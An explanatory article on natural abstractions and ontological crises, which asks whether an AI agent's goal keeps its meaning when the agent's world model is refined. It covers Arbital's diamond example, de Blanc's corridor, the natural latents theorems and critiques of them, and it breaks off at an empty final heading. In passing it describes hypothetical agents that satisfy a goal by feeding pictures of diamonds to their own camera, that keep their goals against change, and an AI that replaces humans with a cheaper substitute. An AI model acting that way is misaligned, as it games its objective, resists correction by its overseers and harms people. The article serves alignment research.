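# Natural abstractions and whether goals stated in them survive changes in an agent's world model

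## How a goal depends on a world model

A natural abstraction is a compact summary of some part of the world that a wide range of minds would come to use. The standard example is temperature, a single number that for most purposes can stand in for the motion of all the molecules in a litre of gas. Natural abstractions matter in AI alignment, the study of how to make artificial agents pursue what people intend, because people have to state an agent's goal in some vocabulary, and an agent that keeps learning may later describe the world in a different one. The change could make the goal meaningless, alter its meaning, or have no effect. The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that very different minds settle on the same high-level concepts. If it is true, goals stated in those concepts might keep their meaning as the agent's understanding deepens. Researchers disagree about whether they would,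 and about whether that would be desirable.

### World models and utility functions

A world model is an agent's internal account of what exists and how it behaves, which the agent uses to predict its observations. People use the term loosely, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) includes learned simulators, video generators and models of physical dynamics among its uses. It adds that a model need only capture the properties relevant to its purpose. For example, a chess player's model of the game can leave out the weight of the pieces.

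*General agents contain world models* (2025) gives a proof that, under certain conditions, a capable agent must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. The agent must observe the environment fully, and the next state must depend only on the present state and the agent's action. The agent must also accept many different goals, some with several steps, and its shortfall from the best possible performance must stay under a fixed limit on all of them. An observer who knows which goal the agent has at each moment can then reconstruct the model from the agent's choices. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments that the agent sees only in part and that behave partly at random. It also covers less general agents, since the proof needs only goals that combine two subgoals.

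The observer recovers a set of predictions this way, but an agent could make the same predictions in different terms. For example, one forecaster may think in fronts and pressure systems and another in parcels of air, and both may predict rain on Tuesday. A world model's ontology is the set of entities and variables the agent uses to write the model.

In the formal literature, a goal is usually represented as a utility function, a rule that gives each state in an ontology a number for how much the agent wants it. "Wants" here means only that the agent picks the actions from which it expects high numbers. The goal depends on a world model because the function's domain is that model's list of possible states. This list changes under refinement, when the agent replaces its model with one that predicts more or explains at a finer grain, possibly with different entities. The original utility function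 is not defined on the new list.

### Diamonds before and after nuclear physics

The standard illustration comes from Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article in an online reference work on alignment. Suppose some programmers want an agent that makes as much diamond as possible. They chose diamond because its amount looks easy to define, as the number of carbon atoms with covalent bonds to four other carbon atoms. The programmers know atomic physics but not nuclear physics, and the agent learns its physics from them. Its world model represents each carbon atom as a basic object of type 6 with a list of the atoms bound to it. In this model, the utility function is precisely defined as the number of type-6 objects whose list contains exactly four other type-6 objects.

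Then the agent runs experiments that only nuclear physics explains well. The better model contains protons, neutrons and electrons, but no objects of type 6.

A human chemist would decide that a carbon atom had been a nucleus with six protons all along. This step is called "utility rebinding" on Arbital, and according to Arbital nobody has a formula that would produce it in general. Without one, what happens depends on the agent's design. If the agent can only consider models made of classical atoms, the simplest one that fits the new data is a giant computer, itself made of atoms, that simulates nuclear and quantum physics and feeds the output to the agent's camera. The agent will then try to increase the amount of diamond in the world outside that computer. An agent that can consider nuclear models will behave the same way if its utility function finds no type-6 objects in them and returns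 the same number for every nuclear state. Being indifferent to everything in a world leads to the same choices as giving that world no probability, so this agent acts only on the small probability that carbon is fundamental after all.

A goal defined over the agent's observations stays well defined when the agent's model of physics changes, because the observations keep their format. But an agent with a goal about camera images has no reason to make diamonds when it could put pictures of them in front of its camera.

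Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected in a comment on the article that the difficulty arises only because of the toy example. He argued that everyone already knows that picking out carbon by hand in a fixed ontology is a dead end. In his view, a more sensible design would let the agent learn what a word refers to from its perceptions, and the same process could relearn it under the new physics. He is surely right about hand-coded goals, but his remedy works only if the second round of learning arrives at the same concept as the first. Whether it would is roughly the question that the natural abstraction hypothesis is meant to answer. According to Arbital, an agent would probably run into this problem well before a revolution in physics, as soon as it found a more efficient way to represent diamonds internally.

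### A corridor with one cell too many

The term for this problem, "ontological crisis", comes from *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011). An agent is in an ontological crisis when its goal is not well defined in its new ontology, and it has to resolve the crisis before it can plan. The paper makes only modest claims for its method, but it remains the clearest worked example of how an agent might carry a goal from one ontology to another.

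The agent's utility function U is defined only on states of its old ontology, O₀. De Blanc looks for a map φ that translates each state of the new ontology, O₁, into a state of O₀. The agent can then score a new state with U∘φ, which translates the state and applies U to the result. If the translation is uncertain, φ gives a probability for each old state, and the new state's utility is the average of the old states' utilities, weighted by those probabilities.

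The method then depends on finding a good φ. De Blanc works with models that have a finite number of hidden states. The current state and the agent's action fix the probabilities of the next state (a table T for each action), and the state fixes the probabilities of what the agent senses (a table A). Both models have the same actions and sensor readings, and only the hidden states differ. He wants φ to depend on the structure of the two models, not on how their states are labelled, and to come close to a one-to-one matching when the models are nearly the same.

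To get this he adds a second map from old states to new ones, which he writes φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse, and requires that each model be able to simulate the other. Start from a new state, translate it into the old model, let the old model predict the effect of an action, and translate the prediction back. The answer should match what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should agree through the translation about what the agent will sense. For every action, then:

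φ⁻¹T₀φ ≈ T₁, φT₁φ⁻¹ ≈ T₀, A₀φ ≈ A₁, A₁φ⁻¹ ≈ A₀

De Blanc measures each mismatch by its Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. De Blanc then searches for the pair of maps with the smallest total divergence.

His test case is an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and a step into an end wall leaves it where it is. Its sensor has three readings: left end, right end, and neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. A simple search from random starting points found several candidate ways to match the new cells to the old ones. The best of ten runs matched left end to left end, right end to right end, new cell 2 to old cell 2, and new cell 4 to old cell 3. It matched new cell 3, the middle one, to old cell 2 with probability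 0.503 and to old cell 3 with probability 0.496.

Composing the goal with this map gives utility 1 for the new right end and 0 for every other cell, as desired. The right end has a unique sensor reading in both models, so the old right end can sensibly translate only to the new one.

De Blanc stops at the easy goal, but his published matrix also determines what would happen to goals he did not try. The last two columns of this table are calculated from his matrix and do not appear in his paper.

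| New cell | Translates to old cell | Goal: right end | Goal: second cell | Goal: anywhere but an end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.503 | 0.999 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The map distorts the goal "stand in the second cell". New cell 2 keeps the full utility of 1, but the middle cell gets about a half. Old cell 2 was one step from the left end and two from the right, while old cell 3 was two from the left and one from the right. The new middle cell is two steps from both ends, so it matches old cell 2 in its distance from the right end and old cell 3 in its distance from the left. The half is a reasonable summary of that resemblance, but it doesn't reflect what the agent wanted, since nothing in the original goal made any cell half as good as another. It would also affect behaviour, because the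 agent would now choose the middle cell for certain over an even chance between cell 2 and a cell worth nothing.

De Blanc notes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true of the end cells. Each interior cell in the old model returns to itself with a probability of about 0.85, which is tolerable, but the new model's middle cell does so with a probability of only 0.276. That cell is the only real addition in the new model, and no state in the old model matches it well.

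The goal in the table's last column, "anywhere but an end", is coarser than "the second cell". It survives the change of model intact, apart from rounding, because it does not depend on the distinction that differs between the models. In this small example, the goals that translate well rest on features that both models have to represent. Five cells are limited evidence, however, and De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says that it is not computationally tractable for large ontologies. The agent's sensor also detects the ends of the corridor directly, whereas it would not detect carbon atoms that way.

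### The natural abstraction hypothesis

If the real world were full of features like the ends of the corridor, most goals people care about might survive a change in world model. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, gives a reason to think so in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. He points out that people care about trees, cars and other people rather than quantum states, so what they value is a function of high-level concepts. His hypothesis about those concepts has three parts.

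Abstractability is the claim that, for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system contains all the information that matters far away from it. A gear has a vast number of atoms, but its angle of rotation is enough to predict the rest of the gearbox. Wentworth explains many such cases by chaos. When balls bounce without friction in a closed box, any slight uncertainty about their positions grows until we know nothing useful about individual balls. The summary consists of the quantities that stay fixed, which are the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box. The ideal gas law is written in terms of these quantities.

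Convergence is the claim that a wide variety of minds learn and use approximately the same summaries. Human-compatibility is the claim that these summaries are the concepts of everyday human thought and language. Wentworth regards abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical questions, and convergence as closer to a question for theorems. When he wrote the post, he thought the tools for testing any of these claims did not yet exist.

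One of these claims can be true without the other. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a post of May 2026, accepts that learners often converge but attributes this to similar data and pressures, much as sharks and dolphins ended up with similar bodies. On that view, agreement between two minds is not yet evidence that a concept belongs to the world rather than to the kind of learner.

For a goal to survive a refinement of the agent's world model, the agent before the change and the agent after it have to agree on the concepts in which the goal is stated. Convergence is therefore the part of the hypothesis that bears most directly on stability. Human-compatibility determines whether people could state their own goals in such concepts. All three parts of the hypothesis are about concepts, so applying it to goals requires a further argument.

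### The orthogonality thesis

The best-known claim about goals themselves is the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defined it as the view that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He allowed some exceptions, such as that a system with very little intelligence may be unable to have a complicated goal, and that a mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

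Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* gives a later version with a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, there can be agents of any intelligence that pursue any goal one could feasibly compute how to achieve. For example, one possible design is a brilliant agent that wants only paperclips. In the strong form, such an agent need not be twisted, inefficient or self-deceived, and its goal brings no difficulty beyond working out which actions would achieve it. The argument is that if aliens offered people a fortune for every paperclip, people would have no special trouble thinking about how to make paperclips, and an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could do the same thinking without the fortune.

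The thesis rules out the idea that a sufficiently clever agent with a misaligned goal, one whose pursuit by a powerful agent would be bad by human standards, must come to see that the goal is foolish and drop it. Neither form of the thesis predicts what anyone will build or implies that every design suits every goal. Arbital gives the example of a design that can only care about its own sensory input and could not easily acquire a goal about diamonds.

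Bostrom's wording of the thesis covers which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. It allows both a modestly intelligent agent and a superintelligent one to want diamonds, but leaves open whether the first would still want them after becoming the second. Bostrom and Arbital both address that question with a separate argument, which Bostrom calls goal-content integrity. An agent that expects to act on its future goals has a reason to keep its present goals, because a future self with different goals would do less to achieve the present ones. Arbital illustrates this with Gandhi, who refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people because he foresees the killings and opposes them.

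The argument works for the pill because Gandhi knows what murder is and can compare the two futures in terms he already has. An agent in an ontological crisis has lost those terms. It may be as determined to keep valuing diamonds as Gandhi is to avoid murder, but that determination doesn't help it work out what now counts as a diamond. This leaves the strong form of the orthogonality thesis vulnerable. Arbital concedes that if an agent had special difficulty working out how to keep pursuing some goals but not others, this would count against the thesis. Critics argue that more intelligence brings a new ontology, which disturbs the goal, so intelligence and goals do not vary independently.

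### Three things that might survive

To say that a goal "survives" refinement can mean at least three things, and much of the disagreement comes from running them together.

The concept may still be available after the world model changes, either because the new model contains it or because it can be computed from what the new model contains. Carbon is an easy case, since an agent whose model includes nuclear physics can identify it by counting protons. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives precise conditions that guarantee one model's concepts can be recovered from another's.

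The concept may still pick out the same things, though this is less certain for carbon. Once the agent knows about neutrons, it learns that some atoms with six protons have two more neutrons than the common kind. These carbon-14 atoms form the same bonds but weigh more. The original goal did not specify whether a lattice of them counts as diamond, and physics does not settle the question. Arbital draws a parallel with chimpanzees. Someone who has only ever sorted the world into people and non-people, and who then learns that minds are made of parts, has to decide how much to care about a creature with some of the parts. Knowing every fact about the creature's brain would not settle that decision. In the corridor, the middle cell's half point settled a similar question, but it came from a formula and nobody had deliberately chosen it.

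Finally, a goal may survive in the sense that the agent still wants the thing. This can fail even when the agent keeps the concept and still applies it to the same things. Some people who realize that everything consists of atoms come to feel that love and friendship cannot matter, although they can still say who their friends are and would pick the same individuals out of a crowd. Arbital suggests that human desires attach to a built-in way of representing other people and do not automatically attach to a description in terms of particles.

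The positions in this debate address different items on that list. The natural abstraction hypothesis is mainly a claim about availability. Its supporters also have good reason to hope that reference stays the same, though that hope is weakest for edge cases like carbon-14. Goal-content integrity is about wanting, and it assumes that the agent can still tell what it wants. Those who argue that deeper models make goals drift mostly grant that an agent could reconstruct its old concepts if it tried, but they doubt that the old goal would determine how to attach it to those concepts again. A theorem that "diamond" translates perfectly from one model to the next would not resolve that doubt. Gandhi's refusal of the pill doesn't help with edge cases like carbon-14.

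## The view that natural concepts carry goals through

The best argument that goals survive a change of world model starts from a theorem about when one model's concepts translate into another's. Wentworth and Lorell's September 2025 paper begins with a problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous: two models can make exactly the same predictions and have nothing in common internally. Two weather forecasters, for instance, might agree about the rain and still be unable to make sense of each other's concepts. In practice, people do manage to understand each other's concepts. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down the possible meanings before hearing them. Wentworth and Lorell look for conditions that would guarantee such translation.

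### Mediation and redundancy

In the paper, two agents, Alice and Bob, each have a probabilistic model of the same two observable things, X₁ and X₂. Each model explains them with a latent variable, a quantity that the model assumes but nobody observes directly. Bob's latent may be quite unlike Alice's. Alice wants to know when her latent will be a function of Bob's, so that its value could be worked out from the value of his.

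When a sealed container of gas has settled to an even temperature, the exact molecular states of two chunks some distance apart, X₁ and X₂, are correlated. Someone who examines X₁ learns something about X₂, because fast molecules in one chunk suggest fast molecules in the other. But someone who already knows the temperature learns nothing more about X₂ from X₁, because collisions have scrambled everything else the chunks might have had in common. The temperature is therefore a mediator, a latent variable that makes the observed parts independent of each other once its value is known.

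She can also work out the temperature very precisely from either chunk alone, since each contains an enormous number of molecules. This makes the temperature redundant, meaning that either part is enough to determine it. A natural latent is a latent variable that is both a mediator and redundant.

Many variables have only one of these properties. In a photograph of a bicycle, any small patch of the bicycle shows its colour, so the colour is redundant across patches, but it does not mediate between them if they also share the lighting of the scene. A variable can also mediate without being redundant. Two sisters' heights have much in common, mostly because of their parents' genes and the household they grew up in, but nobody could work out those genes from one sister's height.

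Real cases satisfy these conditions only approximately, so the paper measures the shortfall in bits of entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and a variable whose value is known has none. The redundancy error is the uncertainty about the latent that remains once one part is known. The mediation error is the information the two parts still share once the latent is known.

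### Any mediator determines any redundant variable

The central theorem is that if one variable mediates between X₁ and X₂, and another is redundant over them, then the mediator determines the redundant variable.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that, with the mediator's value fixed, the redundant variable could still take either of two values. Either X₁ or X₂ alone would be enough to determine which. X₁ would then give information about X₂ even though the mediator's value was already known, which mediation rules out. So the mediator's value determines the value of the redundant variable.

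The argument tolerates small errors, and *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives a compact proof using ordinary inequalities about information. Write Λ for the mediator and R for the redundant variable. The uncertainty about R that remains once Λ is known has a portion that X₂ could resolve and a portion that it could not. The unresolvable portion is no larger than the redundancy error for X₂. The resolvable portion is information that R and X₂ share over and above Λ. Since R is nearly a function of X₁, this cannot exceed what X₁ and X₂ share over and above Λ, plus the redundancy error for X₁. Adding these up gives

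H(R | Λ) ≤ ε_med + ε₁ + ε₂

where the left side is the remaining uncertainty about R, ε_med is the mediation error, and ε₁ and ε₂ are the redundancy errors for the two parts. The same post points out that the steps go through almost unchanged if one replaces entropy with the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. That is useful because it can seem odd to assume a single probability distribution over the private latents of two different agents, and the version with programs doesn't need one.

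A natural latent is both a mediator and a redundant variable. By the theorem, every other mediator determines it, and it determines every other redundant variable, so it is the smallest mediator and the largest redundant variable. Two natural latents over the same parts therefore determine each other. Wentworth and Lorell take this as a reason to expect different minds to arrive at the same latents. They offer an intuition for this, without claiming to have proved it. A system that has to predict one part of the world from another through a narrow channel will tend to keep the smallest summary that suffices, and a system that cannot rely on any single input will tend to track whatever every input reveals.

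### When Alice can count on a translation

The translatability theorem applies this result to Alice and Bob. Suppose they make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and each agent's latent mediates, meaning that it fully explains how the two parts are related. Then Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

The "if" half is immediate, because Alice's latent is redundant and Bob's is a mediator. The "only if" half depends on Bob being free to use any mediator. X₁ itself is one, because someone who already knows X₁ can learn nothing more about X₂ from it. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's in this case, X₁ alone must determine it. Bob could also have chosen X₂, so X₂ alone must determine it too, which makes Alice's latent redundant. It was a mediator by assumption, so it is natural.

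The "only if" half of the theorem depends entirely on allowing for an unusual Bob, whose whole theory of a gas is a complete record of one chunk of it. The theorem therefore does not predict that unnatural concepts disappear. If Alice's concept is not natural, she has no guarantee that every possible Bob can recover it, but the Bob she actually meets may still be able to. For example, if her concept is the exact number of heads in one particular batch of coin flips, a Bob who kept the records can recover that number, but a Bob who remembers only the coin's bias cannot.

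### The coin example

Wentworth and Lorell work through a numerical example. Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. She flips it 1,000 times and computes the median, which amounts to noting whether heads or tails came up more often. Then she flips it another 1,000 times. X₁ is the first batch of flips and X₂ is the second.

The bias mediates exactly, since the flips are independent once the bias is known. The median of the first batch is nearly redundant, because the first batch determines it and the second batch usually has the same median. After seeing the second batch, Carol still has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first.

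A rough calculation in the paper shows where that number comes from. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03 in either direction. About 6% of the coins Carol might have are within 0.03 of fair, and for those the median is close to a toss-up, which is about one bit of uncertainty. For the rest the median is nearly certain, so the average uncertainty is about 6% of one bit, or 0.06 bits.

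The theorem then bounds how uncertain the median can be for someone who knows only the coin's bias. The paper's general formula counts the redundancy error twice, once for each part, and gives a bound of 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. In this example the first batch contributes no error, so the inequality above gives 0.058 bits, which Wentworth and Lorell leave as an exercise. The true value is about 0.04 bits, by a direct calculation that is not in the paper.

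The median is not a natural latent. Knowing that most of the first batch came up heads does not make the two batches independent, because 900 heads in one is still evidence of a large number in the other. But the bias does determine the median, since the theorem requires only that the median be redundant.

### From concepts to goals

Neither theorem is about goals, so the next step is an inference that Wentworth and Lorell don't prove. Let Alice be an agent's old world model and Bob its refined one. Wentworth and Lorell make a similar inference about science. If an old theory correctly predicts two parts of the world, and a new theory explains everything those parts have to do with each other, then a scientist who worked with natural latents over those parts can be sure that her concepts carry over to the new theory. They have in mind cases like Newtonian gravity, which general relativity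 has to reproduce in the appropriate limit.

When the conditions hold, there is a function f that gives the value of the old latent for each value of the new one. The agent can therefore apply its old utility function U to any state of the refined model, as U(f(Λ_new)), so the goal stays defined. The function f serves the same purpose as de Blanc's translation map, but de Blanc had to search for the least bad map, whereas the theorem gives conditions under which an exact map must exist.

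In the diamond example, let X₁ and X₂ be measurements of hardness, density and refraction on the two halves of a stone. Either half is enough to show whether the stone is diamond, so any model that fully explains why the two halves match must also contain enough information to determine this. This holds for a model written in atoms, for one written in protons, neutrons and electrons, and for a physics that nobody has discovered yet. A new model that fully explains the same match therefore keeps the information about diamond, even if it no longer contains the old model's type-6 objects.

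As with Carol's median, a variable need only be redundant to carry over, so the concept in the goal does not have to be a complete summary of anything. This makes the argument stronger than it first appears, because many things people care about seem to be redundant. For example, you can tell that a friend is alive from her voice on the telephone or from her face across a table.

Errors also need not build up from one refinement to the next. The theorem covers any Bob, so an agent's tenth model can take Bob's role with the same bound as its second, but only if the agent translates from its original goal each time. If it translates from its latest translation, the errors can add up.

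The theorem shows that f exists, but it does not show that the agent will look for f or use it. The programmed agent on Arbital that keeps counting type-6 objects would do neither. Goal-content integrity gives an agent that wants diamonds a reason to look for f, and in favourable cases f exists. A designer could also build the search for f into the agent.

### How often the translated goal goes wrong

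For an approximate translation, the theorem bounds the remaining uncertainty in bits, but an agent acting on a goal needs to know how often it will be mistaken, which is a different quantity. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, an earlier post on the same theory, defines "approximately determined" by low entropy and notes that this may or may not mean that some function gives the right answer with high probability.

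When the conditional entropy is low, the best guess is usually right, because a standard inequality in information theory limits its average error probability to half the conditional entropy in bits. For a yes-or-no variable, if the less likely answer has probability p, the best guess is wrong with probability p. The entropy is zero when p is 0 and one bit when p is ½, and between those two points its graph lies above the straight line joining them. The entropy is therefore at least 2p, and averaging over cases preserves the inequality.

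Suppose the agent's goal is for heads to win Carol's first batch, and its refined model represents only the coin's bias. A bound of 0.12 bits means the agent will misjudge whether its goal has been met at most 6% of the time. The tighter bound of 0.058 bits lowers this limit to 2.9%, and the actual rate, calculated directly, is about 1.3%. If the goal has more than two levels of success, the average error in utility is at most the misjudgment rate times the gap in utility between the best and worst outcomes.

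How often the agent is wrong depends heavily on the coin. It will almost never be wrong with a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, but it can only guess with a fair coin. The 6% is an average over coins drawn at random, so it does not apply to an agent that picks its own coins.

### What the guarantee depends on

The old model and the refined one must make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, the parts from which the agent reads the concept. They may disagree about everything else, so the refined model can still predict other things better, which is the usual reason for adopting one. Nuclear physics changed a great deal without changing anyone's expectations about the hardness of a diamond. It did change expectations about a lattice of carbon-14, which is denser than the old model would predict. The theorem does not apply to that lattice, so the edge case from the chemistry example remains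 open.

Two models with nearly the same predictions don't in general have nearly the same natural latents. Suppose the old model assigns a one-in-a-million probability to two streams of static, each 100 million random bits long, being copies of each other, and the refined model rules this out. If the streams really are unrelated, the old model's forecasts are worse by only about a millionth of a bit. Yet in the old model the copied message, if there is one, is an almost perfect natural latent that carries 100 bits on average, and nothing in the refined model corresponds to it, so a goal about the message would no longer refer to anything. That seems the right outcome for a message that never existed, but it shows that having nearly the same predictions is too weak a condition to guarantee that goals carry over.

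The two models must also divide the observations into the same parts. Wentworth and Lorell assume this and usually picture the parts, X₁ and X₂, as separated in space or time. Critics have challenged the assumption of a shared division more strongly than any other.

Finally, a natural latent has to exist, and many pairs of variables have none. An exact one exists only if some quantity can be computed from either variable alone with the same result, and the variables are independent once that quantity is known. In a table with the possible values of X₁ as rows and those of X₂ as columns, the probability must sit in separate blocks that share no row or column, with the two variables independent inside each block. The natural latent is the label of the block. The sisters' heights have no such blocks, since any height in one sister is compatible with a wide range of heights in the other.

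Natural latents are most likely to occur in systems where part of the state is conserved while the rest is scrambled. If one part almost certainly stays the same over a long time, and the rest ends up unrelated to where it started, then the conserved part is approximately a natural latent between the system's present and its future. This would help goals about lasting features of the world survive changes in an agent's world model.

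Even the standard examples fit the definition less closely than they seem to. The paper lists the bias of a die as an approximate natural latent over 1,000 rolls, and recommends treating the rolls as two batches of 500 because the error bound gets worse as the number of parts grows. But a batch of rolls never determines the bias exactly. With a coin, a second batch of the same size narrows the estimate by a factor of about 1.4, or half a bit, however large the batches are. Rounding the bias makes it easier to estimate from one batch, but both batches still carry information about the dropped digits, so they are no longer independent given the rounded bias.

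This matters less for goals than for the theory of concepts. If an agent's goal is for the coin to favour heads, the agent only needs to know whether it does, and either batch is enough to tell unless the coin is very close to fair.

### The critique of 2023

In *Natural Abstractions* (2023), Chan, Lang and Jenner set out Wentworth's programme in detail, proved some of its results rigorously and listed what they thought was missing. Wentworth replied at length and conceded many of their points. Some of their objections apply only to older theorems, but others still hold against the 2025 version.

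The most serious problem for goals concerns encoding. Information theory covers whether one variable determines another, but not how hard the second is to compute from the first. Chan and colleagues give the example of a one-way permutation, a scrambling function from cryptography that is easy to apply. The scrambled message completely determines the original, but recovering the original from it is practically impossible. Similarly, the translation f might exist even if the refined agent has no feasible way to compute it. The agent's goal would then be well defined but useless to it. Wentworth agreed entirely and added that he had spent the previous month on this problem. The 2025 theorems are still stated in terms of entropy, so they do not solve it. The extreme case is unlikely because a learned model has no obvious reason to encrypt its own contents, but only examining trained models can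 show how easy the translation is in practice.

They also objected that the definitions depend on the choice of variables. In their example, two particles on a line are either both to the right of zero or both to the left. The position of either one reveals which side they are on, so that information is redundant. But a physicist could instead describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and these two quantities have no information in common. Physicists use both descriptions, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer either.

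Wentworth answered that the local and causal structure of the universe strongly favours some ways of dividing it up. He argued that an animal's senses do not deliver mixtures of five distant patches of space, and that the result is the same however the inside of each patch is described. One of the critics was unconvinced, arguing that a centre of mass and a set of distances is a perfectly reasonable way to describe a large number of particles, even though it involves all of them at once.

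Wentworth is probably right about ordinary objects, which people and machines both encounter as things in places. His case is weaker for the most abstract physics, where the more dramatic changes of ontology tend to happen. The two particles also show that a concept can survive even when the theorem doesn't guarantee it. An agent that switches to the centre of mass breaks the theorem's assumption, but it can still tell which side the particles are on, because the centre of mass is on the same side.

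Another complaint was that the theorems of the time described infinite limits, while useful concepts apply at finite distances. For example, a gear's speed of rotation matters to someone a few feet away but is lost in the noise for anyone in another galaxy. Wentworth accepted this too, and later admitted that the finite case was harder than he had expected. The 2025 paper is an advance on this problem because it deals with two finite parts and gives an explicit error for each condition.

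The last group of objections was that the theorems prove less than people conclude from them. No theorem showed that minds under pressure to perform well would end up with natural abstractions, or that the summaries would be small. Wentworth, who had once called the claim about small summaries "basically proven", conceded that he had been overexcited.

The theorems also did not show that the abstractions come in separate pieces. Any patch of a gear reveals its rotation speed, its temperature, and any weighted sum of the two, and nothing in the mathematics distinguished these quantities. An agent whose goal is already about speed can still translate that goal into a new world model, since speed is itself redundant. But the theorems would not help someone give an agent a goal about speed rather than a mixture of speed and temperature. Chan and colleagues concluded that belief in the natural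 abstraction hypothesis should rest mostly on other evidence. The newer theorems do not change that, because they establish what follows if a concept is redundant, but not how many of a trained model's concepts are redundant.

### A failed proof and its replacement

The March 2025 version of the paper used "stochastic" natural latents, which may contain random noise that neither part determines. In the coin example, the full bias is stochastic in this sense, since either batch of flips gives an equally good estimate of it but neither fixes its value. *$500 Bounty Problem* (2025) discusses a similar coin with its bias written on a label, where 200 flips are usually enough to guess the label's first binary digit but not the whole label. Results about stochastic latents give a weaker kind of translation, and Wentworth and Lorell later called that version of the paper mediocre because everything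 in it needed an "ugly and confusing caveat". The September version requires latents that each part nearly determines, so it can guarantee a function from Bob's latent to Alice's.

However, stochastic latents are easier to find in data, because a researcher can search for three variables each of which mediates between the other two. The bounty was for a proof that wherever an approximate stochastic latent exists, an approximate deterministic one does too. Such a proof would connect the easily detected latents to those that are certain to translate.

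In August 2025, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* presented a proof that relied on resampling, which replaces the latent with a new one drawn from what a single part reveals about it. The proof also needed a lemma that resampling increases the errors only modestly. In October, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a counterexample in which the error grew more than tenfold. Lorell soon showed that if errors are measured with the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead, no error after resampling exceeds five times the sum of the original errors. This repaired the lemma but not the proof. A new proof, *Redux*, did not appear until August 2026.

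A comment on the new proof identifies a limit to how far anyone could strengthen it. A stochastic latent can report one of two summaries at random, and adjusting the probabilities gives any compromise between their errors. A deterministic latent is restricted to one summary, so if it must match the stochastic latent's mediation error exactly, its redundancy error can be larger by an unlimited factor. Allowing any fixed amount of extra mediation error makes that factor finite.

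None of this affects the theorems in the September paper, which start from deterministic latents and do not use resampling, but it suggests some caution about very new results in the area. *Natural abstractions*, an entry in an online review of alignment research, estimates that one to ten people work on the topic full-time.

### Condensation

The natural latent conditions treat a concept as a single variable shared by all the observed parts, but most concepts apply to only some things, and many are nested, as "spaniel" is inside "dog". Sam Eisenstat developed the theory of condensation to deal with whole systems of concepts. In his review, *Condensation*, Abram Demski contrasts it with Claude Shannon's classical information theory, which is about encoding data when one has to encode all of it. In a follow-up, *Condensation and relevance*, he explains that compression mixes information together,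 while condensation sorts it into separate pieces, so that one can answer a typical question by retrieving only a few of them.

*A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (2026) explains how condensation works. A model may have a separate latent for each subset of the observations, and each latent contributes only to the observations in its subset. The model's score on a group of observations is the sum of the entropies of all latents that contribute to any of them, each conditional on the latents above it. This score is never less than the entropy of the group, and a perfect condensation reaches that minimum for every group.

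The post illustrates this with 36 points on a plane. They form four clusters of roughly the same shape, and the clusters form two groups. One way to model the points is to predict each from all those before it. This describes the whole set efficiently but does badly on a late point on its own, because the prediction depends on every earlier point. A model that generates all 36 points from one long random vector has the same problem with any small subset. A model with separate variables for the shared shape, the centre of each group and the centre of each cluster does well almost everywhere. It is imperfect only because a few points aren't enough to determine a cluster's centre exactly.

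A perfect condensation requires each latent to be readable from any single observation beneath it, which is the redundancy condition again. Any natural latent yields a simple condensation, with at most double the error. Conversely, a condensation yields a weaker kind of natural latent for any group of observations, and recovering that latent may require all but one of them. It yields the full kind when nearly all the information shared within the group is shared by every member.

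Condensation partly answers the complaint about the gear, since it gives conditions under which two agents will divide their knowledge into matching pieces. The match is looser than for natural latents. If two agents both have perfect condensations of the same observations, then a latent in one model, together with all the broader latents above it, determines and is determined by the corresponding set of latents in the other. The centre of a single cluster need not match by itself. For a goal about that cluster, the refined agent would also need the variables for the group and the shared shape. When the condensations are imperfect, some of the information may be in neighbouring concepts, and Eisenstat's more general theorem recovers the old concept from a somewhat larger set of the new model's variables.

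## Whether deeper models keep the concepts humans use

The theorems about natural latents establish which concepts must carry over to a better model, but not whether the concepts people care about are among them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers on AI alignment, has long doubted that they are. In 2022 he wrote that an AI would be "utterly alien on a staggering scale". Wentworth argued in a 2024 post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, that this belief accounts for most of their disagreement. He thought that if he dropped the natural abstraction hypothesis and kept his other views, a 99% chance of catastrophe would seem entirely reasonable. He gave Yudkowsky a 10–20% chance of being basically right about the hypothesis.

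Wentworth also described what could happen to a goal if an AI did not share human concepts. The AI might want to keep humans around, but its own concept of "human" could also cover something that takes fewer resources to maintain and that nobody would recognise as a person. The AI would then replace people with it. In the more realistic version of this scenario, the AI's ontology can express people's concept of a human, but only at great length, so anyone trying to give the AI the goal would have to specify it very precisely. In the crudest version, the ontology cannot express that concept at all.

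### Electrons, actions and effort

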